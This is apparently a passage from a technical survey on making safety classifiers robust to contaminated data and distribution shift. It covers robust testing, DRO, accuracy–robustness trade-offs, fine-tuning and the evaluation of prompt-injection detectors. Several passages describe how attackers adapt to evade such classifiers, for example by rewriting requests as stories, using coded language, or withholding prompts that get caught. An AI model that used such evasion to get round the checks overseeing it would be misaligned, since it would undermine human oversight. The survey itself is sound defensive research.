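Huber's limits depend on ε, and Chen and colleagues note that nobody can estimate ε from the data if the source of the bad data is unrestricted. They recommend a test that compares the share of observations in the region where $p_0$ is larger than $p_1$ with the shares expected under $P_0$ and $P_1$. In the normal example, this amounts to a majority vote, which favours $P_1$ if more than half the readings exceed 1. In the first conversation, the vote is nine to one for harm. Voting ignores how strong each piece of evidence is, so on clean data it needs about 60% more observations than the plain test. The median needs almost the same percentage of extra observations to match the mean.

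*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) constructs pairs of distributions for which a slight underestimate of ε eventually makes the clipped test no better than chance, however much data the analyst collects. A slight overestimate can greatly increase the number of observations required. These are specially built cases in which each observation can take only three values. When ε is small enough relative to the difference between the distributions, contamination barely changes the amount of data the test needs.

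Vallinayagam and colleagues also consider missing data. An attacker who stops sending prompts that the classifier catches removes observations instead of adding them. If up to about 5% of the observations disappear this way, the limits in the normal example widen from ±1.89 to ±4.6. Deleting observations can't create a fake extreme one, so the test can give extreme observations more weight.

A test designed for the least favourable pair also gains too little when the actual data are easier to classify. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, avoid this for observations with a limited number of possible values. Their test estimates the alternative distribution from earlier observations and clips the ratio based on that estimate. It therefore reaches a decision sooner when the data are far from what $P_0$ allows.

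### Training for the worst distribution

Huber fixed the test first and then considered the worst contamination that could follow. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) applies the same idea to training. Ordinary training chooses the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is on one example. DRO instead solves

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal B}\ \mathbb E_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

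where $\mathcal B$ is a set of distributions near the training data.

One well-studied version defines "near" by an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. The adversary can then change how much each training example counts, up to a limit δ on the divergence, but can't add new examples. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 0.1 and a tenth has a loss of 3. With the Pearson divergence (the average squared change in weight) and δ = 0.5, the adversary multiplies the weight of the hard example by 3.1 and the weight of the others by 0.76. The hard example's share of the total weight rises from 10% to 31%, so training puts more emphasis on reducing its loss.

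A robust estimator does the reverse, giving outliers less weight. Huber's, for example, gives a reading 4σ from the fit about a third of the weight of one near the centre. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference to timing. In robust statistics, the data were corrupted before the analyst saw them, so the analyst can look for signs of the corruption and try to undo it. In DRO, the distribution changes after the analyst has committed to a model, so the analyst can only prepare for the worst case.

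A safety classifier can have a high loss on an example because the label is wrong or because the training data contains few examples like it. Giving more weight to high-loss examples helps the classifier learn from rare, correctly labelled ones, such as attacks in coded language. But if a reviewer labelled a harmless chemistry question as harmful, the extra weight teaches the classifier that mistake.

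Mislabeled examples and coded attacks can both have high losses, so somebody has to read the examples to tell them apart. Suppose 1% of 100,000 training examples have wrong labels and another 0.2% are coded attacks. If all of them have high losses, five out of six of the hard examples are mislabeled, and DRO would mostly give more weight to mislabeled examples. But a reviewer needs to check only about 1,200 examples to find the labeling mistakes, and then it makes sense to give the remaining hard examples more weight.

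### Why reweighting single examples can change nothing

Even with perfect labels, DRO with an f-divergence can lead back to the ordinary classifier. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2018. Their first theorem concerns the error rate, which counts each example as simply right or wrong. All errors then look the same to the adversary, whose best move is to increase the weight of all of them equally. If a classifier has error rate $R$, its worst-case error rate under the Pearson divergence is

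$$R+\sqrt{\delta R(1-R)}$$

as long as the budget is small enough to leave every weight positive. With δ = 0.5, an error rate of 5% becomes 20.4% and an error rate of 6% becomes 22.8%. The classifier with fewer ordinary errors always does at least as well in the worst case too, so choosing by worst-case error selects the same classifier as choosing by ordinary error.

One classifier might miss every coded attack and get everything else right, while another makes the same number of errors spread over all kinds of traffic. If coded attacks become common, the first classifier's error rate rises sharply, while the second's hardly changes. The formula gives both the same worst-case error because the adversary can put extra weight on the examples each classifier gets wrong.

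Training uses a smoother loss than the error rate, but Hu and colleagues show that this doesn't solve the problem. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, DRO still leads to the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and an ordinary model that outputs a single score, a solution to the DRO problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss that is more sensitive to outliers. In their experiments with linear models, this kind of DRO had a higher ordinary error than standard training on all eight data sets.

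The theorem on error rates assumes that all errors count equally. If an operator penalizes misses much more than false alarms, the loss has more than two levels, so two classifiers with the same average loss can differ in the worst case. The adversary can still pick out individual examples, but traffic rarely changes that way. When coded attacks spread, the ones the classifier catches become more common along with the ones it misses.

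### Protecting groups

Hu and colleagues' remedy has the user sort the training data into groups and lets the adversary change only how common each group is. On a data set about adult incomes, with the two labels as the groups, this reduced the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. On a set of satellite images, it raised the ordinary error from 25.2% to 32.2% and left the worst-case error unchanged.

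Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, brought this idea, known as Group DRO, to large neural network classifiers. Group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb E_{P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It increases the weights of groups with high losses and scales each group's contribution to the model update by its weight. A model that does well on every group also does well on any mixture of them. Only the training data need group labels, so the classifier can run on new inputs without them.

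Sagawa and colleagues chose groups that would expose a network's reliance on misleading shortcuts. Their Waterbirds data set has 4,795 training photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 photographs show a waterbird over land. An ordinary network reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but 60.0% on its worst group. In another data set, CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, and blond men are rare. An ordinary network averaged 94.8% accuracy there but only 41.1% on its worst group.

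At first, Group DRO barely helped. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was also 41.1%. The networks were large enough to fit every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and Group DRO had nothing to improve. The failures appeared only on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by penalizing large weights much more heavily than usual. With the heavy penalty, ordinary training classified 37.8% of the rare group on CelebA correctly, while Group DRO reached 86.7%.

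They then compared three methods, each with its best settings. Upweighting, the simplest alternative, samples all groups equally often. MultiNLI is a language task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

| Data set | Accuracy | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
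| | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowers average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points (the "premium," in Anscombe's terms) and raises worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points (the "protection"). Upweighting is worth trying first but is unreliable, because it provides most of that protection on the two image tasks and none on MultiNLI.

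For a safety classifier, the groups could combine the label with the form of the text, such as harmless questions that contain alarming words, or attacks written as code. The developer has to choose these groups in advance and find examples of each. Sagawa and colleagues report that Group DRO still works when the groups are somewhat wrong, but it gives no guarantee for kinds of attack that are missing from every group.

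Wrong labels can do more harm in worst-case training than in ordinary training. If a tenth of the labels in one small group are wrong, a network that can't memorize them will keep a high loss on that group, and the algorithm may keep increasing the group's weight while reducing the weight of the others. It is safer to check the labels within each group before training.

Losing two points of accuracy is also more serious than it looks. It adds 20,000 errors per million requests, about 20 times the number of false alarms from a classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate. An operator could raise the threshold after training to bring the false alarms back down, but that would lower recall, possibly most in the groups that Group DRO was meant to protect. Average and worst-group accuracy don't show how much recall each group would keep at that threshold, so a developer has to compare recall in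 each group at the false positive rate the operator will use.

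## Whether learned models must give up accuracy to become robust

Group DRO raises accuracy on the worst group but lowers average accuracy. A better training method might avoid that loss if the method causes it, but not if the task itself does. Researchers have argued about this since 2018, mostly using image classifiers. Some study tiny changes to an input that an adversary computes to fool a particular model. Others study natural shift, such as medical images from a new hospital, which nobody designed to cause errors. The evidence that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable is much stronger for the adversary's changes than for natural shift.

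### Many weak clues

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an artificial task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

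Suppose $p$ is 95%, $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is right only 95% of the time, so ordinary training favours the weak features.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. This change is small next to the weak features' standard deviation of 1, but the average now gives the wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The strong feature is as accurate as before because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

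Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an accuracy of $1-\delta$ on clean data has an accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$ under this attack. With $p$ at 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can reach at most 19%. In 5% of clean cases, the strong feature is wrong and contradicts the weak ones, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. Under attack, the strong feature is right 95% of the time, but these cases look the same as the clean conflicts, so a classifier that follows the strong feature in a fifth of them gets 19% right overall.

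A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. Raising accuracy on clean data to 99% would reduce accuracy under attack to at most 19%. More training data wouldn't raise that limit, because it comes from the data distribution.

Experiments on real images gave similar results. Tsipras and colleagues used adversarial training, which looks for the most damaging small change to each training image and then trains on the changed image. With few training images, this improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits. With the full data sets, it reduced ordinary accuracy, and training against stronger adversaries reduced it further. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller changes could fool the more accurate ones. On one of its fitted curves, the change an attacker needs roughly halves as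 accuracy rises from 70% to 80%.

### Setting the price with a weight

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave developers a way to choose how much accuracy to give up. They split the error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the decision boundary that a change of size ε can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

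$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(X),Y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L\big(f(X),f(X')\big)\Big]$$

The first term penalizes wrong answers. The second penalizes any difference between the outputs for an input $X$ and for the worst nearby input $X'$. The weight $1/\lambda$ determines how much the second term counts. (Here ε is the largest change the adversary can make to an input. In the contamination model it was a fraction of the data.)

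Zhang and colleagues tested different weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The adversary could change each colour value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight rises, each added point of robustness comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of accuracy under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3. On handwritten digits, where the classes are easier to tell apart, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 added 4.6 points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The trade-off depends heavily on the task, so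 the CIFAR-10 figures are no guide to how much clean accuracy a safety classifier would lose.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that classifiers of real images can in principle be robust without losing accuracy, because the classes are far enough apart. In CIFAR-10, the two most similar training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one colour value, about seven times the change allowed to the adversary. Classes in the other three image datasets they tested were also well separated, apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

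If any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfect classifier exists that no change smaller than $r$ can fool. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An image moved by less than $r$ is still closer to its own class than to any other. For two classes, Yang and colleagues write this classifier as the sign of

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X^-)-\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X^+)}{2r}$$

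where $\mathcal X^+$ and $\mathcal X^-$ are the sets of all possible inputs in each class. The output changes gradually as the input moves, so a small change can't reverse it.

Tsipras and colleagues' task does not meet the separation condition. Its classes overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and normal distributions have no upper or lower limit. The adversary can also shift each weak feature by as much as the distance between the two class means. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off on images comes from current training methods.

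Their own measurements support part of this. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network resisted attacks on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of new ones, so it could fit the training data robustly, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new images. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and often helps with new data. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout still reached 96.7% on clean images, so dropout narrowed the gap in clean accuracy but did not close it.

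More training data may further reduce the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) use an ordinary classifier to label unlabelled examples, then add them to robust training. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also treats the amount of training data as crucial to learning a robust classifier that works on new inputs.

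The separation argument proves only that a suitable classifier exists. That classifier uses the distance from its input to every image that could belong to each class. Nobody knows all these distances, and a method that estimates them from a training set may generalize badly.

The argument is also weaker for text. Adding or deleting "not" can reverse the correct label of a request, so harmful and harmless requests can be very close together. And if reviewers consider the user's purpose, the same chemistry question from two people can get different labels. The classes then overlap, as in Tsipras and colleagues' task, and a classifier that sees only the text can't avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The amount of overlap depends on the policy and on how much context the classifier receives.

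### Accuracy on the line

Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually also more accurate under natural shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on familiar and shifted data. Most models lost accuracy on the shifted data, but when the researchers plotted one accuracy against the other, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line for many data sets.

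The line is clearest after a probit transformation, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the line explained 99.7% of the variation between models for one remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the size of the training set, the length of training or the settings moved models along the line but not off it.

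If probit-transformed accuracy on the shifted data is a linear function of probit-transformed nominal accuracy, with slope 0.7 and intercept zero, a model with 95% nominal accuracy gets 87.5% on the shifted data, and a model with 90% gets 81.5%. Improving nominal accuracy then also improves accuracy under shift, so there is no trade-off between the two.

The line also gives a fairer measure of robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness as

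$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{nominal}}(f)\big)$$

where β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from a model's nominal accuracy. A model with 90% nominal accuracy and 85% under shift has an effective robustness of 3.5 points in the example above. It is still worse on both kinds of data than the model with 95% and 87.5%, whose effective robustness is zero. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method brings about. A useful method improves both measures, and none of the models they tested in 2020 did so by a large amount.

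*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding more data of the same kind doesn't raise effective robustness either. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, had unusually high effective robustness when applied to new tasks without further training. The paper attributes this to the variety of CLIP's training data.

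Miller and colleagues also found data sets where accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data did not follow a clear line. On Camelyon17, where classifiers look for tumours in tissue images, models that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate on images from a new one. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals was therefore almost no help in choosing a model for the new one.

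### When the more accurate model does worse

The line can even slope downwards. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) re-examined Camelyon17 by retraining only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, for between one and ten passes through the data. They also trained thousands more classifiers with a method that makes them rely on different features. In nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital eventually fell as accuracy at the familiar ones kept rising. The same happened to varying degrees on four of five other data sets, including Waterbirds.

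Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward slope disappeared. Developers who keep only the models with the best nominal accuracy have the same problem, because they discard the models that would have shown the trade-off.

The trade-off arises when a classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but misleads later. Suppose that a sign of genuine harm gives the right answer 90% of the time everywhere, while a certain slang term gives it 95% of the time in the training data and 40% a year later. A classifier that uses the slang term scores higher in validation (testing on held-out familiar data) and much lower in use. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding such a feature lowers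 the error on familiar data and, if the shift is large enough, raises it on shifted data. Small shifts leave most features useful, so accuracy on familiar and shifted data often rises together. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often one rises while the other falls.

Wrong labels can also reverse the relationship between nominal accuracy and accuracy under shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, higher nominal accuracy went with higher accuracy under shift. When they corrupted labels with 50% probability and trained the networks to fit every example, higher nominal accuracy went with lower accuracy under shift. Stopping training early or otherwise limiting the networks made the relationship positive again, though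 weaker than with correct labels.

A network can memorize a wrong label only by using some irrelevant detail of the example. Each detail may have little effect on its own, but the effects add up. Suppose a classifier gives an item a correct score of +1 and also puts a weight of 0.01 on each of 100 irrelevant features. If a shift lowers each feature by 0.5, the score falls to 0.5 and the answer is still right. With 400 such features, the score falls to −1 and the answer is wrong.

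More data can make this worse. If 1% of labels are wrong, a set of 10,000 examples contains 100 errors to memorize, and a set of a million contains 10,000. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised nominal accuracy and lowered accuracy under shift. But a 50% corruption rate is far higher than most developers would tolerate, and in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits, the slope stayed positive when few labels were wrong. A developer with a few per cent of labels wrong has reason to prevent memorization, but can't assume that the slope has reversed.

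### How fine-tuning damages useful features

Most safety classifiers start from a pretrained model, and how a developer adapts that model affects the classifier's robustness. Fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights, while linear probing keeps them fixed and trains only a final layer on top, like a simple probe on a language model's activations. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts in image data.

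| Method | Average accuracy, familiar data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning gained 2 points on familiar data and lost 7 on shifted data. A small example shows why. Suppose the correct output is $2x_1+2x_2$ and pretraining has found the useful feature $z=x_1+x_2$. The final layer multiplies $z$ by a number that starts at 1 and should be 2. In all of the new training data, $x_2$ is zero.

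Linear probing learns the multiplier 2 and is right everywhere. Fine-tuning raises the multiplier to about 1.41 while changing the feature to $1.41x_1+x_2$, so the output is $2x_1+1.41x_2$. This fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't zero. The coefficient of $x_2$ in the feature never changed because no training example involved $x_2$.

Training the final layer first avoids this. Fine-tuning then starts with the multiplier at 2 and the error at zero, so it doesn't change the feature. In real networks the final layer is never perfect, but Kumar and colleagues measured changes to the features about 20 times smaller with this method on one of their data sets. The method matched or beat plain fine-tuning on all ten shifts.

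Linear probing's advantage over fine-tuning depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. Fine-tuning did better on two shifted test sets built to resemble the originals closely. Early stopping restored the upward slope in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, but it helped fine-tuning little in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point using the shifted data, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

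### Averaging two sets of weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, repaired the damage after training. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages each weight of the original model, $\theta_0$, with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned model, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

They applied it to CLIP and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with α set to 0.5. The shifted tests included sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions.

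| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two | 86.8% | 76.9% |

The averaged model beat both of its source models on both measures. On six further shifts, averaging improved the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered its accuracy on familiar data by at most 0.3 points. Averaging doesn't increase the compute needed to run the model, since the result is a single set of weights.

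Wortsman and colleagues explain the gain most clearly for models in which fine-tuning changes only the final layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the outputs. The fine-tuned model is more confident on familiar images and the original is more confident on shifted ones, so the better model tends to determine the averaged output in each case. The explanation is less complete when fine-tuning changes the whole network. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network no better than chance, but a model and its fine-tuned version are similar enough for averaging to work.

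The same experiments show why nominal accuracy is a poor guide to choosing fine-tuning settings. Two values of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under shift up to 8 points apart.

A developer could try this with a guard model if the original language model can already do the task. It can if it answers "safe" or "unsafe" to a written instruction and the guard model answers in the same form. If the developer has replaced the output layer, the original model has no matching weights to average with the new layer's, and it makes more sense to train the new layer first.

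### Language models and text since 2025

Newer work on text confirms some of this. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) trained three fake-news classifiers on 38,826 articles from one collection, ISOT, and tested them on short claims from another, LIAR. All three were nearly perfect on ISOT, but on LIAR they were less accurate than labeling every claim "real", which is right 56% of the time. The best had an area under the ROC curve of 0.57, barely above chance.

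Because none of the models transferred, their collapse is little evidence for or against a trade-off. A milder test in the same study, which changed only the topic of the articles, is more useful. DistilBERT, a small language model, did at least as well as a simpler linear model on familiar data, but its performance dropped more on the new topic. The validation score was highest where performance on the new topic was worst, which is the problem Teney and colleagues describe.

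*HACo-Det* (2025) tests how well detectors find machine-written sentences in texts that people and language models wrote together. Fine-tuned detectors generalized worst to unfamiliar kinds of text, and some methods based on simple text statistics generalized best. But when the training texts were research papers or Wikipedia articles, almost every method did better on the unfamiliar texts than on the familiar ones. Some texts are easier to classify than others, so a raw rise or fall in accuracy can't show how robust a detector is. Comparing accuracy with a baseline, such as the line used to calculate effective robustness, corrects for this.

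Testing on several shifts also helps. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) gives a way to check whether success on one shifted test predicts success on another. It fine-tunes language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, removes the part of each test result that nominal accuracy explains, and correlates the remainders across tests. Developers can run the same calculation on their own test sets before relying on any one of them.

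Weight averaging has also helped language models with reasoning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages early and late versions of models trained on reasoning problems, including Google's Gemma-2-2B. The averaged models were more likely to solve a problem in at least one of several attempts. This makes it more plausible that averaging would help a guard model, but a developer would still have to test it on harmful and harmless requests.

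### Worst-case changes and natural shift

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, the TRADES figures and the separation argument concern small changes chosen to fool a particular model, while the accuracy line, its exceptions, feature damage and weight averaging concern natural shift. Miller and colleagues use a simple model to show why results about one kind of change don't carry over to the other. In their model, the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, and a shift moves the two distributions in opposite directions.

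A linear classifier has 95% accuracy in 10,000 dimensions, and a shift moves each class's cloud of points by three standard deviations. If the direction of the shift is random, accuracy typically changes by about 0.3 points, because that direction is almost certainly nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses. An adversary who knows the classifier can pick the worst direction, and a shift of the same size then lowers accuracy to about 9%.

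For small worst-case changes, the methods tested on CIFAR-10 and similar images gained robustness but lost a noticeable amount of clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues give good reasons to think that better methods can reduce this loss when the classes are well separated. For natural shift, the evidence doesn't show a general tradeoff. Better nominal accuracy often helps robustness, and training the final layer first or averaging weights has improved both nominal and shifted accuracy. A tradeoff does appear when the most accurate classifier relies on shortcuts. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that the remedy is to rely on features that cause the label, but identifying those features is difficult.

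Attacks on a safety classifier share features with both small worst-case changes and ordinary distribution shift. An attacker who rewrites a request as a story changes nearly every word, so a guarantee against small changes doesn't apply. The attacker also chooses the rewrite because it gets past the classifier, so it may be among the inputs the classifier handles worst. A developer therefore needs separate tests for new kinds of ordinary traffic and for attackers who adapt to the classifier, and can't use a good result on one as evidence about the other.

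## Measuring how a safety classifier degrades

A developer can estimate before release how much a classifier will lose under distribution shift, provided that the test data differ from the training data in the ways that later traffic will. The test has four steps:

1. List the ways in which traffic is likely to differ from the training data.
2. For each one, hold out a whole kind of data, such as a source, a subject or a language, so that the classifier never sees it in training.
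3. Set the threshold once, on familiar harmless traffic, at the false positive rate the operator will accept.
4. Keep that threshold and measure recall and the false positive rate on each held-out kind. Report every result, along with the worst and the average.

### Why a random split hides the problem

In the usual, simpler test, the developer pools all the labelled data and sets aside a random fifth for testing, so every kind of example in the test also appears in training. Suppose all the emails in the pool are harmless and all the forum posts are harmful. A classifier that has only learned to recognize emails gets every email in the test right, but in use it also labels harmful emails as harmless.

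Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect on probes that detect harmful requests and prompt injection (instructions planted in text a model will read), using 105,000 examples from 18 public datasets. When Fomin split the examples at random into training and test sets, the area under the ROC curve was 0.996. When Fomin instead trained on 17 datasets and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the area fell to 0.912, so the share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For probes on three other language models, the area fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

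The drop in accuracy varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. Fomin used different samples of each dataset for the two figures, so the gaps are approximate. On harmless datasets that the probe hadn't seen, the false positive rate ranged from 0.4% to 17.4% at the same threshold.

Eleven of the datasets each contain only harmful or only harmless examples, and a separate classifier could identify which dataset an example came from 96.6% of the time. Recognizing the dataset is therefore often enough to get the label right. This can't fully explain the gap, because five datasets with a real mixture of labels showed an average gap of 12.5 points. Removing the 14 features that depended most on particular datasets also changed the result very little.

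Rewritten copies of one example can leak across a split in the same way. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a test suite for prompt-injection detectors, keeps all paraphrases of an example on the same side of the split. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) does the same with AI agent records that share a scenario and a user request, and it fixes the test set before any training.

If the same people built two datasets in the same way, it is safer to hold out both, because holding out only one still lets the classifier learn the shared pattern from the other. The method also needs a new training run for each kind of data held out, which takes minutes for a simple probe but may take too much compute for a guard model. In that case, a developer can hold out a few large groups instead.

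### Choosing what to hold out

Sources and subjects are the easiest to hold out because most datasets already record them. *PolicyShiftGuard* tests for a change in the meaning of the label by holding out whole policy definitions, so the classifier has to apply rules it never saw in training. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses three fixed sets of unfamiliar data, one of which pairs attacks with harmless prompts worded like attacks.

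The part of the exchange that a classifier screens can also change. In *TRACE* (2026), 14 of 18 models were best at judging users' prompts, second best at final responses, and worst at the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Good results on prompts are therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on reasoning.

Sometimes the training data contain nothing suitable to hold out, as in a 2026 competition where entrants judged whether an AI model's reasoning was safe. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the requests included harmful ones, disguised ones and harmless ones with risky-sounding words. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports that the training examples were all in one language and typically ran to 8,000–12,000 characters, while the test examples came in more than 15 languages and averaged 424 characters.

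The competition scored entries by macro F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall, and macro F1 averages F1 over the two labels. Random guessing on a balanced set scores about 0.5.

| Condrey's method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Weighted word counts | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| Search for refusals | 0.624 | 0.350 |
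| Decision trees on 28 features | 0.502 | 0.362 |

The two methods with the best validation scores also had the two best test scores, though in the opposite order, so these four results don't show the inverse relationship between validation and test scores that Condrey describes. Validation was most misleading about the level of performance. One model scored 0.834 in validation but did no better than guessing on the test set.

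Condrey's final system scored 0.66 and came third of seven. It relied mainly on two simpler questions: whether the user's request was harmful, and whether the model had refused it. A developer who expects shorter texts or new languages could also test methods on shortened or translated versions of some existing examples before choosing between them.

### Fixing the threshold first

Evaluators should set the threshold using familiar harmless traffic because that is what the operator has before release. Picking a new threshold for each shifted test set would use labels that the operator won't have when the shift happens.

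The threshold should be chosen to meet a target false positive rate, not to maximize F1. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random seed, and each time chose the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although F1 on familiar data hardly differed between runs. Most of the detector's scores were close to 0 or 1, so almost any threshold gave the same F1.

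*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) follows the recommended order by first setting a threshold that flags 5% of harmless emails from one company, then applying it unchanged to other emails, Wikipedia articles and web pages. The paper claims good performance on these other sources only for texts cut to 100 words, because the right threshold for full-length texts depends on their length.

After testing the fixed threshold, evaluators can try other thresholds on the shifted data to see whether a new one could restore performance or whether the scores of harmful and harmless inputs now overlap too much for that.

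In Shire and Kim's tests, the scores had mixed. Their detector reached an F1 above 0.98 on familiar data but flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security and related subjects. Most of the false alarms had scores above 0.9, and no threshold brought their rate below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more. (Shire and Kim chose these prompts for their subject, so the 31% doesn't predict the rate in ordinary traffic.)

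### How many examples a test needs

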